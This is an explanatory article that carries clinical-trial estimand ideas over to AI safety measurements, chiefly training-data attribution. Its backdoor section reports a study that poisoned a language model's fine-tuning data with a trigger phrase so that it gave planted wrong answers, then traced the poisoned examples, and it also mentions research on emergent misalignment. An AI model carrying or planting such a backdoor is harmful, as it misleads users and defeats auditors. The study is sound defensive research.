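# Defining what counterfactual an AI safety measurement estimates

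## What is an estimand, and why do clinical trials state it first?

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, defined before anyone picks a method of calculating it. The term comes from statistics. Medicine took it up in earnest after 2019, when the council that harmonises drug rules across countries adopted a guideline telling trial teams to write down the estimand before choosing their analysis.

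AI safety research has the same need. Researchers ask how a model would have behaved without one of its training examples or internal components, or with real users instead of in a test. They also ask how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Each of these questions concerns something that did not happen, and most can reasonably be interpreted in several ways that give different numbers. Trialists faced this problem earlier and in simpler cases, so their approach is a good place to start.

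The guideline is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), usually known by its code, E9(R1). Its glossary defines three separate terms. The estimand is the target, the estimator is the method of analysis used to calculate an answer from the data, and the estimate is the resulting number. Suppose a town wants to know the mean height of its adult residents. That mean is the estimand. Averaging the heights of 200 randomly chosen adult residents is an estimator, and a result of 171 centimetres is an estimate. Averaging the heights of 200 members of the local basketball club would also give a number, but it would estimate a different quantity.

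### Potential outcomes

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the idea with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. If we somehow knew that he would have lived without the transplant, we could say that the transplant caused his death. Zeus has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on Zeus is the difference between the two.

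Nobody can observe both a person's outcome with treatment, Y(1), and the same person's outcome without it, Y(0), so trials estimate averages. If chance alone decides who gets a drug, the treated group can stand in for everybody under treatment and the control group for everybody without it. The difference between the group means then estimates E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the average effect in the population. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions this requires. A person's observed outcome must be the potential outcome for the treatment they received (consistency), everyone must have had some chance of landing in either group (positivity), and assignment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes (exchangeability). Random assignment ensures positivity and exchangeability.

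Hernán and Robins also require that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome. If news of a transplant for another patient, Hera, would upset Zeus enough to kill him, then "the effect of a transplant on Zeus" has no single value until someone specifies whether Hera gets one.

### One invented trial, several effects

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a control group with no access to it. In the drug group, 60 patients take the drug, and 21 of them recover. The other 40 don't take it, and 5 of them recover. In the control group, 20 patients recover. We treat these recovery rates as exact, ignoring sampling noise. How well does the drug work?

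If we count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, 26 of 100 recovered in the drug group and 20 of 100 in the control group. The difference of 6 percentage points is the effect of assignment, also called the intention-to-treat effect. Estimating it requires almost no assumptions, because randomisation made the groups alike. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue that this number correctly measures the effect of assignment even when many patients skip the drug, although people often call it "biased towards the null" in that case. A health service deciding whether to offer the drug to patients like these might want to know the effect of assignment.

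A patient who fully intends to take the drug wants a different number, the effect among people who take it when offered. Because chance formed the groups, about 60 of the 100 controls would also have taken the drug, though nobody can identify them. We can still calculate their recovery rate if assignment affects recovery only through taking the drug. In that case, refusers recover at the same rate in both groups, so 5 of the 40 controls who would have refused the drug recover. That leaves 15 recoveries among the 60 who would have taken it, a rate of 25 percent. In the group offered the drug, 21 of the 60 takers recovered, or 35 percent, so the effect among takers is 10 percentage points.

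The same answer comes from a division:

effect among takers = (effect of assignment on recovery) ÷ (effect of assignment on taking the drug) = 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points

Hernán and Robins explain that the ratio inflates the effect of assignment to make up for poor adherence. When everyone complies, the denominator is 1 and the two effects are equal. The assumption behind the division fails if, for example, assignment to the drug also brings extra clinic visits that help patients. The estimated effect of the drug then includes the benefit of the visits. Data can sometimes show that the assumption is false but can never prove that it holds.

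Comparing the 60 takers with all 100 controls gives a biased estimate of the drug's effect, 35 − 20 = 15 points. Even without the drug, the would-be takers recover at 25 percent and the refusers at 12.5 percent, perhaps because the would-be takers were less ill or look after themselves better. So 5 of the 15 points come from the difference between takers and refusers, and the 15 points are not the drug's effect on any group of patients.

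The remaining estimand is the per-protocol effect, the effect there would have been if everyone had followed the assigned treatment. It covers everybody, including the 40 who refused, and Hernán and colleagues warn that it is commonly confused with the effect among those who complied. To calculate it, an analyst needs the refusers' recovery rate under the drug, which the trial could not observe because no refuser took it. If all 40 would have recovered on the drug, there would have been 61 recoveries per 100 with everyone taking it, and the effect would be 41 points. If none would have, there would have been 21 recoveries and the effect would be 1 point. The trial's data are consistent with anything in between. For example, the effect would be 10 points if refusers benefited by the same 10 points as takers, and 6 points if refusers did not benefit at all.

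Narrowing that range to one number requires an extra assumption, which the trial's data cannot confirm. One option is to assume that the drug works equally well in people who take it and people who refuse it. Hernán and Robins think this is implausible for most treatments. For instance, people who quit smoking gain very different amounts of weight, and some lose weight. The other option is to assume that we have measured and adjusted for every factor that influences both taking the drug and recovering.

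### The 2019 addendum

ICH's original E9 guideline, from 1998, discussed no alternative to the intention-to-treat effect. Trial teams still pursued other effects when patients strayed from the protocol, often by analysing only those who had complied. Drury and colleagues trace the revised guideline, E9(R1), to worries about that practice and to a 2010 report on missing data by the US National Research Council, which made estimating the causal estimand the main goal of a trial. ICH adopted E9(R1) in November 2019, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued it as guidance in May 2021 under the title *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021). According to *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and several other places required drug applications to include estimands by 2024, though trials may not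 follow the rules closely in practice.

ICH tells trial teams to define the trial's objective first, then the estimand, then the estimator, and then a sensitivity analysis that varies the estimator's assumptions while keeping the same estimand. It warns them not to let the data collection or the method of analysis determine the estimand. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial where the analysis did so. The trial compared the drug dupilumab with a placebo, and its investigators analysed the data "on an intention-to-treat basis". The analysts treated every measurement made after a patient stopped the drug or took rescue medicine as missing, and their statistical model implicitly filled in the missing values. They therefore estimated the effect if every patient had stayed on the drug and none had needed rescue medicine, although a reader would take the result to be the effect of assignment.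 Only a reader who knew how the model worked could have discovered the difference.

Stating the estimand first also lets investigators plan which data to collect. If the estimand covers patients who quit the drug, investigators have to keep measuring them after they quit, because later analysis cannot fully make up for missed visits.

An estimand under E9(R1) has four attributes: the treatments compared, the population of patients, the variable measured in each patient, and a population-level summary such as a difference in means. Kahan and colleagues and Drury and colleagues count a fifth, the handling of intercurrent events. Hernán and colleagues count four and doubt that the original text intended a fifth. The count matters little, because ICH requires a complete estimand to make clear how these events are handled.

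An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the outcome means or whether it exists. Examples include stopping the drug, taking an extra medicine, death, and the amputation of a leg when the outcome is the state of a foot ulcer. If a patient moves away and misses the last visit, the outcome exists but nobody recorded it, so this is missing data and a problem for the estimator.

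ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and a trial may use different ones for different events. The examples below come from trials that the revised version of *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) restates as estimands. The last column follows one imaginary patient, taken from Kahan and colleagues, who scores 3 at month 1, then stops treatment, and scores 5 at month 2, when the trial measures its outcome.

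| Strategy | Treatment of the event | Example | Value for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whether or not the event occurs | Blood sugar at week 26 in patients assigned semaglutide, including those who stopped or took rescue medicine | 5 |
| Hypothetical | Use the outcome as it would have been without the event | Blood sugar at week 26 if everyone had stayed on treatment and no rescue medicine had been available | 9, a value that nobody observes and analysts must estimate |
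| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome | A patient who needs surgery for nasal polyps gets the worst possible polyp score | 0, the score the investigators chose for stopping |
| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the event | Heart attacks and strokes up to 30 days after a patient stops an arthritis drug | 3 |
| Principal stratum | Restrict the population to people who would, or would not, have the event | Vaccine efficacy among people who would get both doses on time in either group | None; the patient is outside the population |

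In the invented trial, where the event is failing to take the drug, a treatment policy strategy gives 6 points and a principal stratum strategy restricted to would-be takers gives 10. A hypothetical strategy gives between 1 and 41 points, depending on the assumptions. A composite strategy that counts every refuser as a failure gives 21 − 20 = 1 point. Kahan and colleagues advise against composite strategies when the event can occur in only one group, as in this trial.

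They also sort the strategies by the assumptions each requires. In a randomised trial with no missing data, the treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment strategies require few assumptions. The hypothetical and principal stratum strategies require strong assumptions that can't be tested with the trial's data.

Hypothetical strategies can also be underspecified, a problem that matters well beyond medicine. "If the patient had not stopped" can describe several scenarios. Suppose patients stop taking dupilumab because of mild headaches. Kahan and colleagues imagine them continuing with a painkiller, on a lower dose, or despite the headaches, and each version could lead to a different outcome. The estimand has no definite value until the investigator specifies how the patient would have avoided stopping.

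### The target trial, and a dispute

In the rival target trial framework, researchers start by writing the full protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, even if nobody will ever run it. The protocol specifies the eligibility criteria, the treatment strategies, the assignment, the outcome, the start and end of follow-up, and the causal contrast, such as the effect of assignment or the per-protocol effect. The framework grew out of studies that use existing records to imitate a trial. In October 2026 Hernán and colleagues argued that it subsumes E9(R1) and shows where E9(R1) goes wrong.

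They object partly to the order of steps in E9(R1), which has teams consider "discontinuation" as an intercurrent event before they have specified the treatment strategy. A realistic strategy for semaglutide specifies a starting dose, adjustments every three months, and stopping in case of serious side effects or lack of benefit. A patient who quits because of a serious side effect has followed this strategy, while one who quits because he dislikes his doctor has departed from it. Considering discontinuation first encourages teams to treat both patients as the same problem. However, E9(R1) does allow teams to separate events by their reasons.

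A more serious criticism is that some of the five strategies do not yield a usable estimand. Hernán and colleagues accept treatment policy, which is the effect of assignment, and composites, which are a choice of outcome. They argue that "while on treatment" is an estimator rather than an estimand, because it specifies which data to use. Principal strata consist of people whom doctors cannot identify when choosing a treatment, so the effect in them is "of no direct relevance" to the decision. Some hypothetical scenarios, such as continuing a drug through serious side effects, are ones nobody would choose to bring about. ICH had already expressed doubt that regulators have an interest in what would have happened if patients who quit over an adverse reaction had continued.

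Defenders of E9(R1) had met several of these objections a year earlier. Drury and colleagues write the while-on-treatment strategy as a comparison of potential outcomes. Let T(a) be the time at which a patient assigned treatment a stops taking it or reaches the end of the trial, and let Y(a, t) record whether that patient has had a heart attack or stroke by time t. The estimand is then

E[Y(1, T(1))] − E[Y(0, T(0))]

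This is a definite quantity that exists independently of any dataset, so calling the strategy a mere estimator goes too far. It may still be the wrong quantity to estimate. If a drug makes patients quit early, they have less time on treatment in which to have a heart attack, so the drug looks safer. Drury and colleagues accept that the estimand becomes hard to interpret when patients stop at different rates in the two groups, and suggest counting events relative to time on treatment instead.

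They are firmer about hypothetical strategies. A treatment policy result on a drug's label averages over patients who took the drug, quit it, or added other medicines. Someone deciding whether to take the drug may reasonably want to know the effect of the drug itself. They call it unhelpful to suggest that the effects of assignment and adherence are the only ones that matter.

They acknowledge that the principal stratum strategy needs untestable assumptions, and they leave open how valuable it is. The strategy remains in use, and *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (May 2026) is a tutorial on it. At least one of Kahan and colleagues' cases fits a real decision. FLO-ELA, a trial in emergency bowel surgery, compared two ways of giving fluids during the operation, and some patients had their surgery cancelled after randomisation. The investigators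 wanted the effect in patients who would have surgery under either assignment. An anaesthetist choosing between the two methods in the operating theatre already knows that the operation is going ahead. Hernán and colleagues' objection applies when the person choosing a treatment can't tell whether a patient belongs to the stratum, which is usually the case with side effects and survival.

### How a model comes out of training

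To ask such questions about AI, a reader needs a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples, and training is the search for weights that make it small. The search goes in gradient steps. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

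new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Each step normally uses only a small batch of examples. The random seed is the number that determines the computer's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Early stopping means ending the run before the loss on the training examples reaches a minimum, usually because performance on new data has stopped improving. Runs also end before reaching a minimum when the computing budget runs out.

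The loss of a neural network is non-convex, with many valleys, so where a training run ends can depend on where it starts. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, every long enough run with suitable steps would end at the same lowest level. For example, a network with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² has two lowest points, at w = 1 and w = −1. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at w = 0.1 moves to 0.14, 0.19 and 0.27 on its way to 1, while a run that starts at −0.1 heads for −1. After three steps, neither run has reached a minimum.

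Real networks have far more than two solutions. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so any solution has many equivalent copies. Other valleys contain networks that fit the training examples equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce networks that differ in this way.

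### What any "what if" question has to fix

A trialist cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but an engineer can rerun a training procedure with one thing changed. The engineer must still decide which runs to compare, even though rerunning seems to give direct access to the counterfactual. In both fields, a "what if" question has a definite answer only once someone has specified six things. The table lists them for the per-protocol effect in the invented trial and for one possible question about a training run. Changing any entry changes the question. For example, if the trial's effect of assignment had been summarized as a ratio, the same 26 and 20 recoveries would have given 1.3 instead of 6 points.

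| Item | Drug trial | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All patients eligible for the trial | One model from one seed, or the models from all seeds |
| Change made | Everyone takes the drug | One example leaves the training data |
| Comparison | Nobody takes it | The full training data |
| What is held fixed | Access to all other care | The seed, the other examples and the number of steps |
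| Outcome | Recovery by a set date | The model's loss on a chosen test question |
| Summary | Difference in recovery rates | Difference in loss, for one run or averaged over seeds |

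## Why does "what if this training example had been missing?" have several answers?

Data attribution means estimating how training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. Much of the field grew out of a question that Koh and Liang (2017) phrased in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* as "what would happen if we did not have this training point". The question has at least four answers, even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

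### Two weights and two steps

The model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. For an input (x₁, x₂) it predicts ax₁ + bx₂. We train it on two examples, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a target of 1. The loss is the average of half the squared error:

loss = ½ × [½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)²]

Only the second example involves b. The gradient for b is ½(b − 1), so a step of size 1 halves the distance between b and 1. Two steps take b from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so the model predicts 0.75 at (0, 1). How would that prediction change without the second example?

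We can retrain without the example from the original starting weights, which is called leave-one-out retraining from a cold start. Nothing then moves b, so b stays at 0 and the prediction changes by 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

We can also differentiate through the steps of the training run, a method called unrolled differentiation. Let the second example have weight w, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each step multiplies the distance between b and 1 by (1 − w/2), so after two steps b = 1 − (1 − w/2)². The slope of this curve is 1 − w/2, which is 0.5 at w = 1. Following that slope from w = 1 down to w = 0 changes the prediction by −0.5.

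An influence function is a formula that uses gradients and curvature at the trained weights to estimate the effect of slightly reweighting an example. Koh and Liang treat removing one of n examples as reducing its weight by 1/n. The second example's own loss is ½(b − 1)², with gradient b − 1 = −0.25 at the trained weights, and the curvature of the average loss in b is ½. The formula, without the damping constant that practitioners often add to the curvature, gives

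change in b ≈ (1/n) × gradient ÷ curvature = ½ × (−0.25) ÷ ½ = −0.25

Finally, we can drop the example and continue training from the weights we already have, which is called a warm start. No remaining example involves b, so b stays at 0.75 and the change is 0.

All four calculations are exact, with no sampling noise. They disagree more as training gets longer. After T steps, b = 1 − 0.5ᵀ, and they give −(1 − 0.5ᵀ), −T × 0.5ᵀ, −0.5ᵀ and 0.

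| Training steps | Retraining from scratch | Derivative through the run | Influence formula | Continuing from trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.97 | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.999 | −0.01 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Unlimited | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With unlimited training, the model fits the second example perfectly. The example's gradient is then zero, so giving it slightly more or less weight changes nothing. But the model's prediction at (0, 1) comes entirely from that example. Without it, every value of b fits the remaining data equally well, so the final b depends only on where the run started.

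### Contribution and sensitivity

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an example's contribution to a model from the model's sensitivity to the example. Retraining measures contribution, but it requires the training algorithm. Someone who has only the final weights can't repeat the original training, but can train the model further to measure its sensitivity to the example.

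Wei and colleagues correct for the fact that a network that has not reached a minimum will change under further training even if no example is removed. They compare the model trained further without the example to one trained further on all the data. In the two-weight model, b stays at 0.75 without the second example and tends to 1 with it, so the corrected answer tends to −0.25 rather than 0. The correction also prevents a misleading result for the first example, which does not affect b. If we drop that example and continue training, the prediction at (0, 1) rises by 0.25, entirely because of the extra training.

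The choice of starting weights can also affect what a validation experiment measures. Koh and Liang checked their formula against retraining. Their logistic regression had a single minimum, so the starting point made no difference. For a small image network that had not converged, they removed each example and trained for 30,000 more steps from the trained weights, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes. This is good evidence about a warm start, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a cold start. The results can differ, since in the two-weight model a warm start gives 0 and a cold start gives −0.75.

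### Li and colleagues' three-part specification

In September 2026 Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, proposed a standard way of writing down such questions. A specification has three parts: a behaviour, an intervention and a counterfactual training process. The behaviour is a number computed from the model, such as its loss on a test question. The intervention is what happens to the training example, such as removal or extra weight. The process turns that intervention into a new model. The influence of example k on the behaviour at a query q is then

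I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

where B is the behaviour, θ the trained model, θₖ the model that the process produces after the intervention on example k, and E an average over any randomness in training or evaluation.

In the two-weight model, the behaviour is always the prediction at (0, 1). Retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights both remove the example, but they use different processes. The derivative through the run uses the same process as retraining from scratch, but its intervention is a tiny reweighting of the example, whose effect we then scaled up to estimate full removal.

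The formula uses the existing model θ as its baseline. To answer Wei and colleagues' corrected question, the baseline must instead be the model after further training on all the data. Changing the baseline shifts every example's score by the same amount, so an example that was scored as harmful can be scored as helpful, but the ranking of examples stays the same.

Li and colleagues sort the common methods by what they implicitly specify:

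| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | The model's output on the query | Add an artificial loss that ignores the example's label | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One step |
| Trajectory-based, such as TracIn | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects added up along the training run |
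| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimisation near the trained weights |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour | Remove the example | Retraining |

TracIn's place in the table is debatable. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) defined its ideal version as the total drop in test loss over the training steps that used the example, without removing or reweighting anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd, in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), call this an "orthogonal perspective", since the earlier methods they cover define influence by changes to the training set. The practical version uses saved checkpoints, and Pruthi and colleagues do give it a counterfactual reading, as an approximation of the influence an example would have had if training had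 visited it at each checkpoint.

They also argue that their question is better than removal when the data contain copies. Suppose our training set had two copies of the second example and we trained without limit. Deleting one copy would change nothing, because the other would still bring b to 1. TracIn would give the two copies equal credit for the fall in loss. Someone deciding whether to delete a single document wants to know the effect of deleting it, while someone dividing a payment among the document's suppliers might prefer equal credit.

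Two methods can therefore disagree because they target different quantities, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch, or because at least one misses the quantity it targets, which they call approximation error. The same gap can be either, depending on the stated target. The derivative's −0.5 is off by 0.25 if we want the effect of removal under retraining from scratch, but exact if we want the model's response to a small reweighting. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) had already called the separation of target from approximation a major lesson of recent work on attribution. Li and colleagues add a common notation and experiments that measure how much each part of the specification matters.

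### Exact rankings that disagree

To rule out approximation error, Li and colleagues began with a problem they could solve almost exactly. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, with a penalty on large weights that guarantees the training objective has a single minimum. They then ranked 1,000 training examples by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, and repeated the ranking while changing one part of the specification at a time.

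Giving the loss a single minimum removes some, but not all, of the disagreement in the two-weight model. Suppose we add a small penalty, 0.005 × (a² + b²), to the loss and train to convergence. With all the data, b settles at 0.98. Without the second example, the penalty pulls b to 0 from any starting point, so cold and warm starts both give −0.98. The influence formula still gives only −0.02, because slightly reweighting an example that the model already fits well is very different from removing it.

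Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Li and colleagues then repeated the comparisons with a small neural network trained on 10,000 photographs from another dataset, CIFAR-10. The logit in the table is the model's raw score for the correct answer, before conversion to a probability, and the margin is that score minus the highest score for any other answer.

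| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step and re-optimisation after an infinitesimal reweighting | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The most striking disagreement is in the last row, between gradient similarity and influence functions, which are both popular. Even in a convex problem, the quantities they target rank the training examples in almost unrelated orders, so calculating those quantities more accurately would not make the rankings agree.

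By contrast, choosing between removal and reweighting hardly mattered for the logistic regression when the reweighting was small. At an extra weight of 0.00001, τ was 0.980. With 20,000 examples, the others usually make up for a missing one, unlike in the two-weight model. The agreement disappeared in the neural network. This may be partly because the network had not reached a minimum, so re-optimising it would move its weights even if no example were removed or reweighted.

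Once the specification was fixed, the remaining disagreement was approximation error, which grew with the size of the change. Linear approximations ranked examples well for small steps and small reweightings, and worse for large ones. The logit was an exception because it is a linear function of the weights in this model, so a linear approximation to a single step stays accurate at any step size.

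### Finding mislabelled and corrupted examples

Nobody can compute exact rankings for a large model, so Li and colleagues used tasks where they had planted the bad examples themselves. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 45,000 photographs, 20 percent of them with wrong labels, and set aside 5,000 correctly labelled photographs to define the behaviour. They scored each method on how well it ranked the mislabelled examples above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.2, the share of bad labels. GradSim uses gradient similarity, and LiSSA is a way of calculating influence functions.

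| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA would rank well ahead of TracIn in a comparison that used only the loss, the usual default, but behind TracIn in one that used only the logit.

Li and colleagues also removed the top-ranked 10 percent of examples and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when the ranking came from TracIn with the logit, and by 1.06 when it came from TracIn with the loss. The smaller gains are less certain, because removing a random 1 percent of the data lowered accuracy by 2.58 points while removing a random 5 percent lowered it by only 0.83. Something other than the missing data must be changing accuracy by a point or two.

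The language-model experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on school science questions with multiple-choice answers and written explanations. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation taken from a different question. A random ranking would score about 0.1 at finding either group. The attribution methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers when the behaviour was the answer's logit or margin, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where GradSim scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss on the whole response was better at finding bad explanations than wrong answers, probably because averaging over a long response dilutes the effect of the one token that holds the answer.

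### Tracing a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In another fine-tuning set for Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues planted 500 poisoned examples, each with a question labelled "Review Set", a trigger phrase about a "calibration protocol", and a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same trigger in a question labelled "Practice Set" but gave the right answer, so a method could not succeed by finding the trigger alone. The remaining 4,000 examples were clean. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9 percent of triggered "Review Set" questions and was about 94 percent accurate on the control questions.

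TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the poisoned examples when the behaviour was the answer logit, 0.782 with the answer margin, 0.481 with the loss on the whole response and 0.104 with the loss on the explanation. The low score for the explanation is expected, because the poisoned examples kept their original explanations. Three other gradient methods, GradSim, TRAK and LESS, scored below 0.23 with every behaviour. GradSim's low scores may have the same cause as the zeros in the last row of the two-weight table. It uses gradients at the final weights, where the gradients of well-fitted examples are close to zero, while TracIn also uses gradients from earlier in training.

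Li and colleagues then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest with the answer logit and retrained. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9 to 5.3 percent, close to the 5.0 percent they got by removing all the poisoned examples. The removed set contained only 84 percent of the poisoned examples, but the 80 or so that remained were too few to sustain the backdoor.

This is strong evidence about the selected group but much weaker evidence about any single score, because removing one poisoned example out of 500 would probably have left the backdoor working. Each example's leave-one-out effect could be close to zero even though the examples together caused the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists such missed group effects and leave-one-out's sensitivity to randomness in retraining among the reasons why researchers increasingly doubt it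 as a target.

The success also depended on knowing the trigger and the planted answer, which an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor would not have. When Li and colleagues left the trigger out of the query, or measured the model's tendency to give the correct answer instead of the planted one, no combination of method and behaviour scored above 0.309. The results also varied by model. TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.855 on Google's Gemma-2-9B but 0.464 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which learned a weaker backdoor. On Llama, a simple comparison of the model's internal representations did better, at 0.626.

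### Choosing the behaviour

No behaviour measure was best for every method and task. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the measure jointly with the method and the task, and check the selected examples by retraining where they can. This is sensible practical advice, but it conflicts with ICH's rule that the method of analysis must not determine the estimand. Separating the behaviour of interest from the proxy used to measure it resolves the conflict. In the backdoor experiment, the behaviour of interest was whether the model gave the planted answer when triggered. Gradient methods can't differentiate a yes-or-no outcome, so they need a proxy such as the logit or the loss. A researcher can fix the behaviour of interest in advance and treat the proxy as part of the estimator, judging it by how well it recovers the effect on that behaviour.

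*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The loss on one test response depends heavily on that response's wording, so the researchers used the strength of an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil" as a proxy for the broader behaviour. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on that strength, then filtered the data and retrained. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, this beat standard influence functions on all four datasets they tried, with almost the same amount of compute. The result applies to evil behaviour in general only as far as the direction and the language model that graded the responses capture it.

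A change on the training side of the formula can matter just as much. A language model's loss on a word or word fragment is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compared this with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], and showed that

gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

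As the model becomes confident in a word, 1 − p approaches zero and the usual gradient disappears, even if that word taught the model the fact. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient for the training documents instead. On a benchmark for tracing facts to their sources, they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained. Factual accuracy dropped by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent when TRAK used the usual gradient. The new score is not the effect of reweighting a document in the actual training run, since that run used the ordinary loss, but it was much better at finding documents whose removal matters. How closely a formula follows its derivation is therefore a poor guide to how well it estimates the effect of removal.

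Many evaluations skip retraining and check whether the top-ranked examples look relevant, which is yet another target. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that have a given property, and kept the queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. In the model trained on the most text, the share reached 86 percent for constructions such as "there are few cars" but only 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". The share for reflexives was much higher in models trained on less text. For facts, it was at most 35 percent.

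For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a typical top-ranked sentence mentioned only Paris or only France. The method may have ranked such a sentence highly by mistake, or the sentence may have made the model more likely to answer "Paris". Retraining without the top-ranked sentences could show which explanation is right, but the only sentences Sindlinger and colleagues removed for retraining were the ones they had chosen in advance.

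## What does an influence function estimate in a network stopped early?

An influence function estimates how far a model's best-fitting weights would move if one training example counted slightly less. A network stopped early has not reached those weights, so the estimate needs another interpretation. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) proposed one that much later work relies on.

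### From one reweighted example to a formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss on n training examples when the model has weights θ, and let Lₖ(θ) be the loss on example k. If we reduce the weight of example k by ε, training minimises

J(θ) − ε × Lₖ(θ)

Setting ε to 1/n removes the example. Write θ(ε) for the weights that minimise this objective, so that θ(0) is the model trained on everything. The gradient is zero at a minimum:

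∇J(θ(ε)) − ε × ∇Lₖ(θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

H × θ′(0) − ∇Lₖ(θ(0)) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Solving for θ′(0) gives the rate at which the optimum moves as the example loses weight. To estimate the effect of removal, we follow that rate in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n:

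change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇Lₖ(θ(0))

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test question gives the predicted change in that loss.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training targets are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is half the squared error. The best θ is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, a change of −2. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula gives ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. This is off by 0.5 because the best θ doesn't change linearly with ε, though the error would be tiny with thousands of examples.

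### Three assumptions

The derivation needs the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Otherwise H may have no inverse. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and some in which it curves downwards. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier whose most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation meant to correct it was about 0.0001.

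Practitioners therefore add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction. They often also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights. G has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so G plus damping always has an inverse.

Another assumption is that there is only one optimum. Neural networks usually have many, and the formula describes only how the nearby one moves.

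The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has converged, since it begins by setting the gradient to zero. In a network stopped early, the gradient is not zero.

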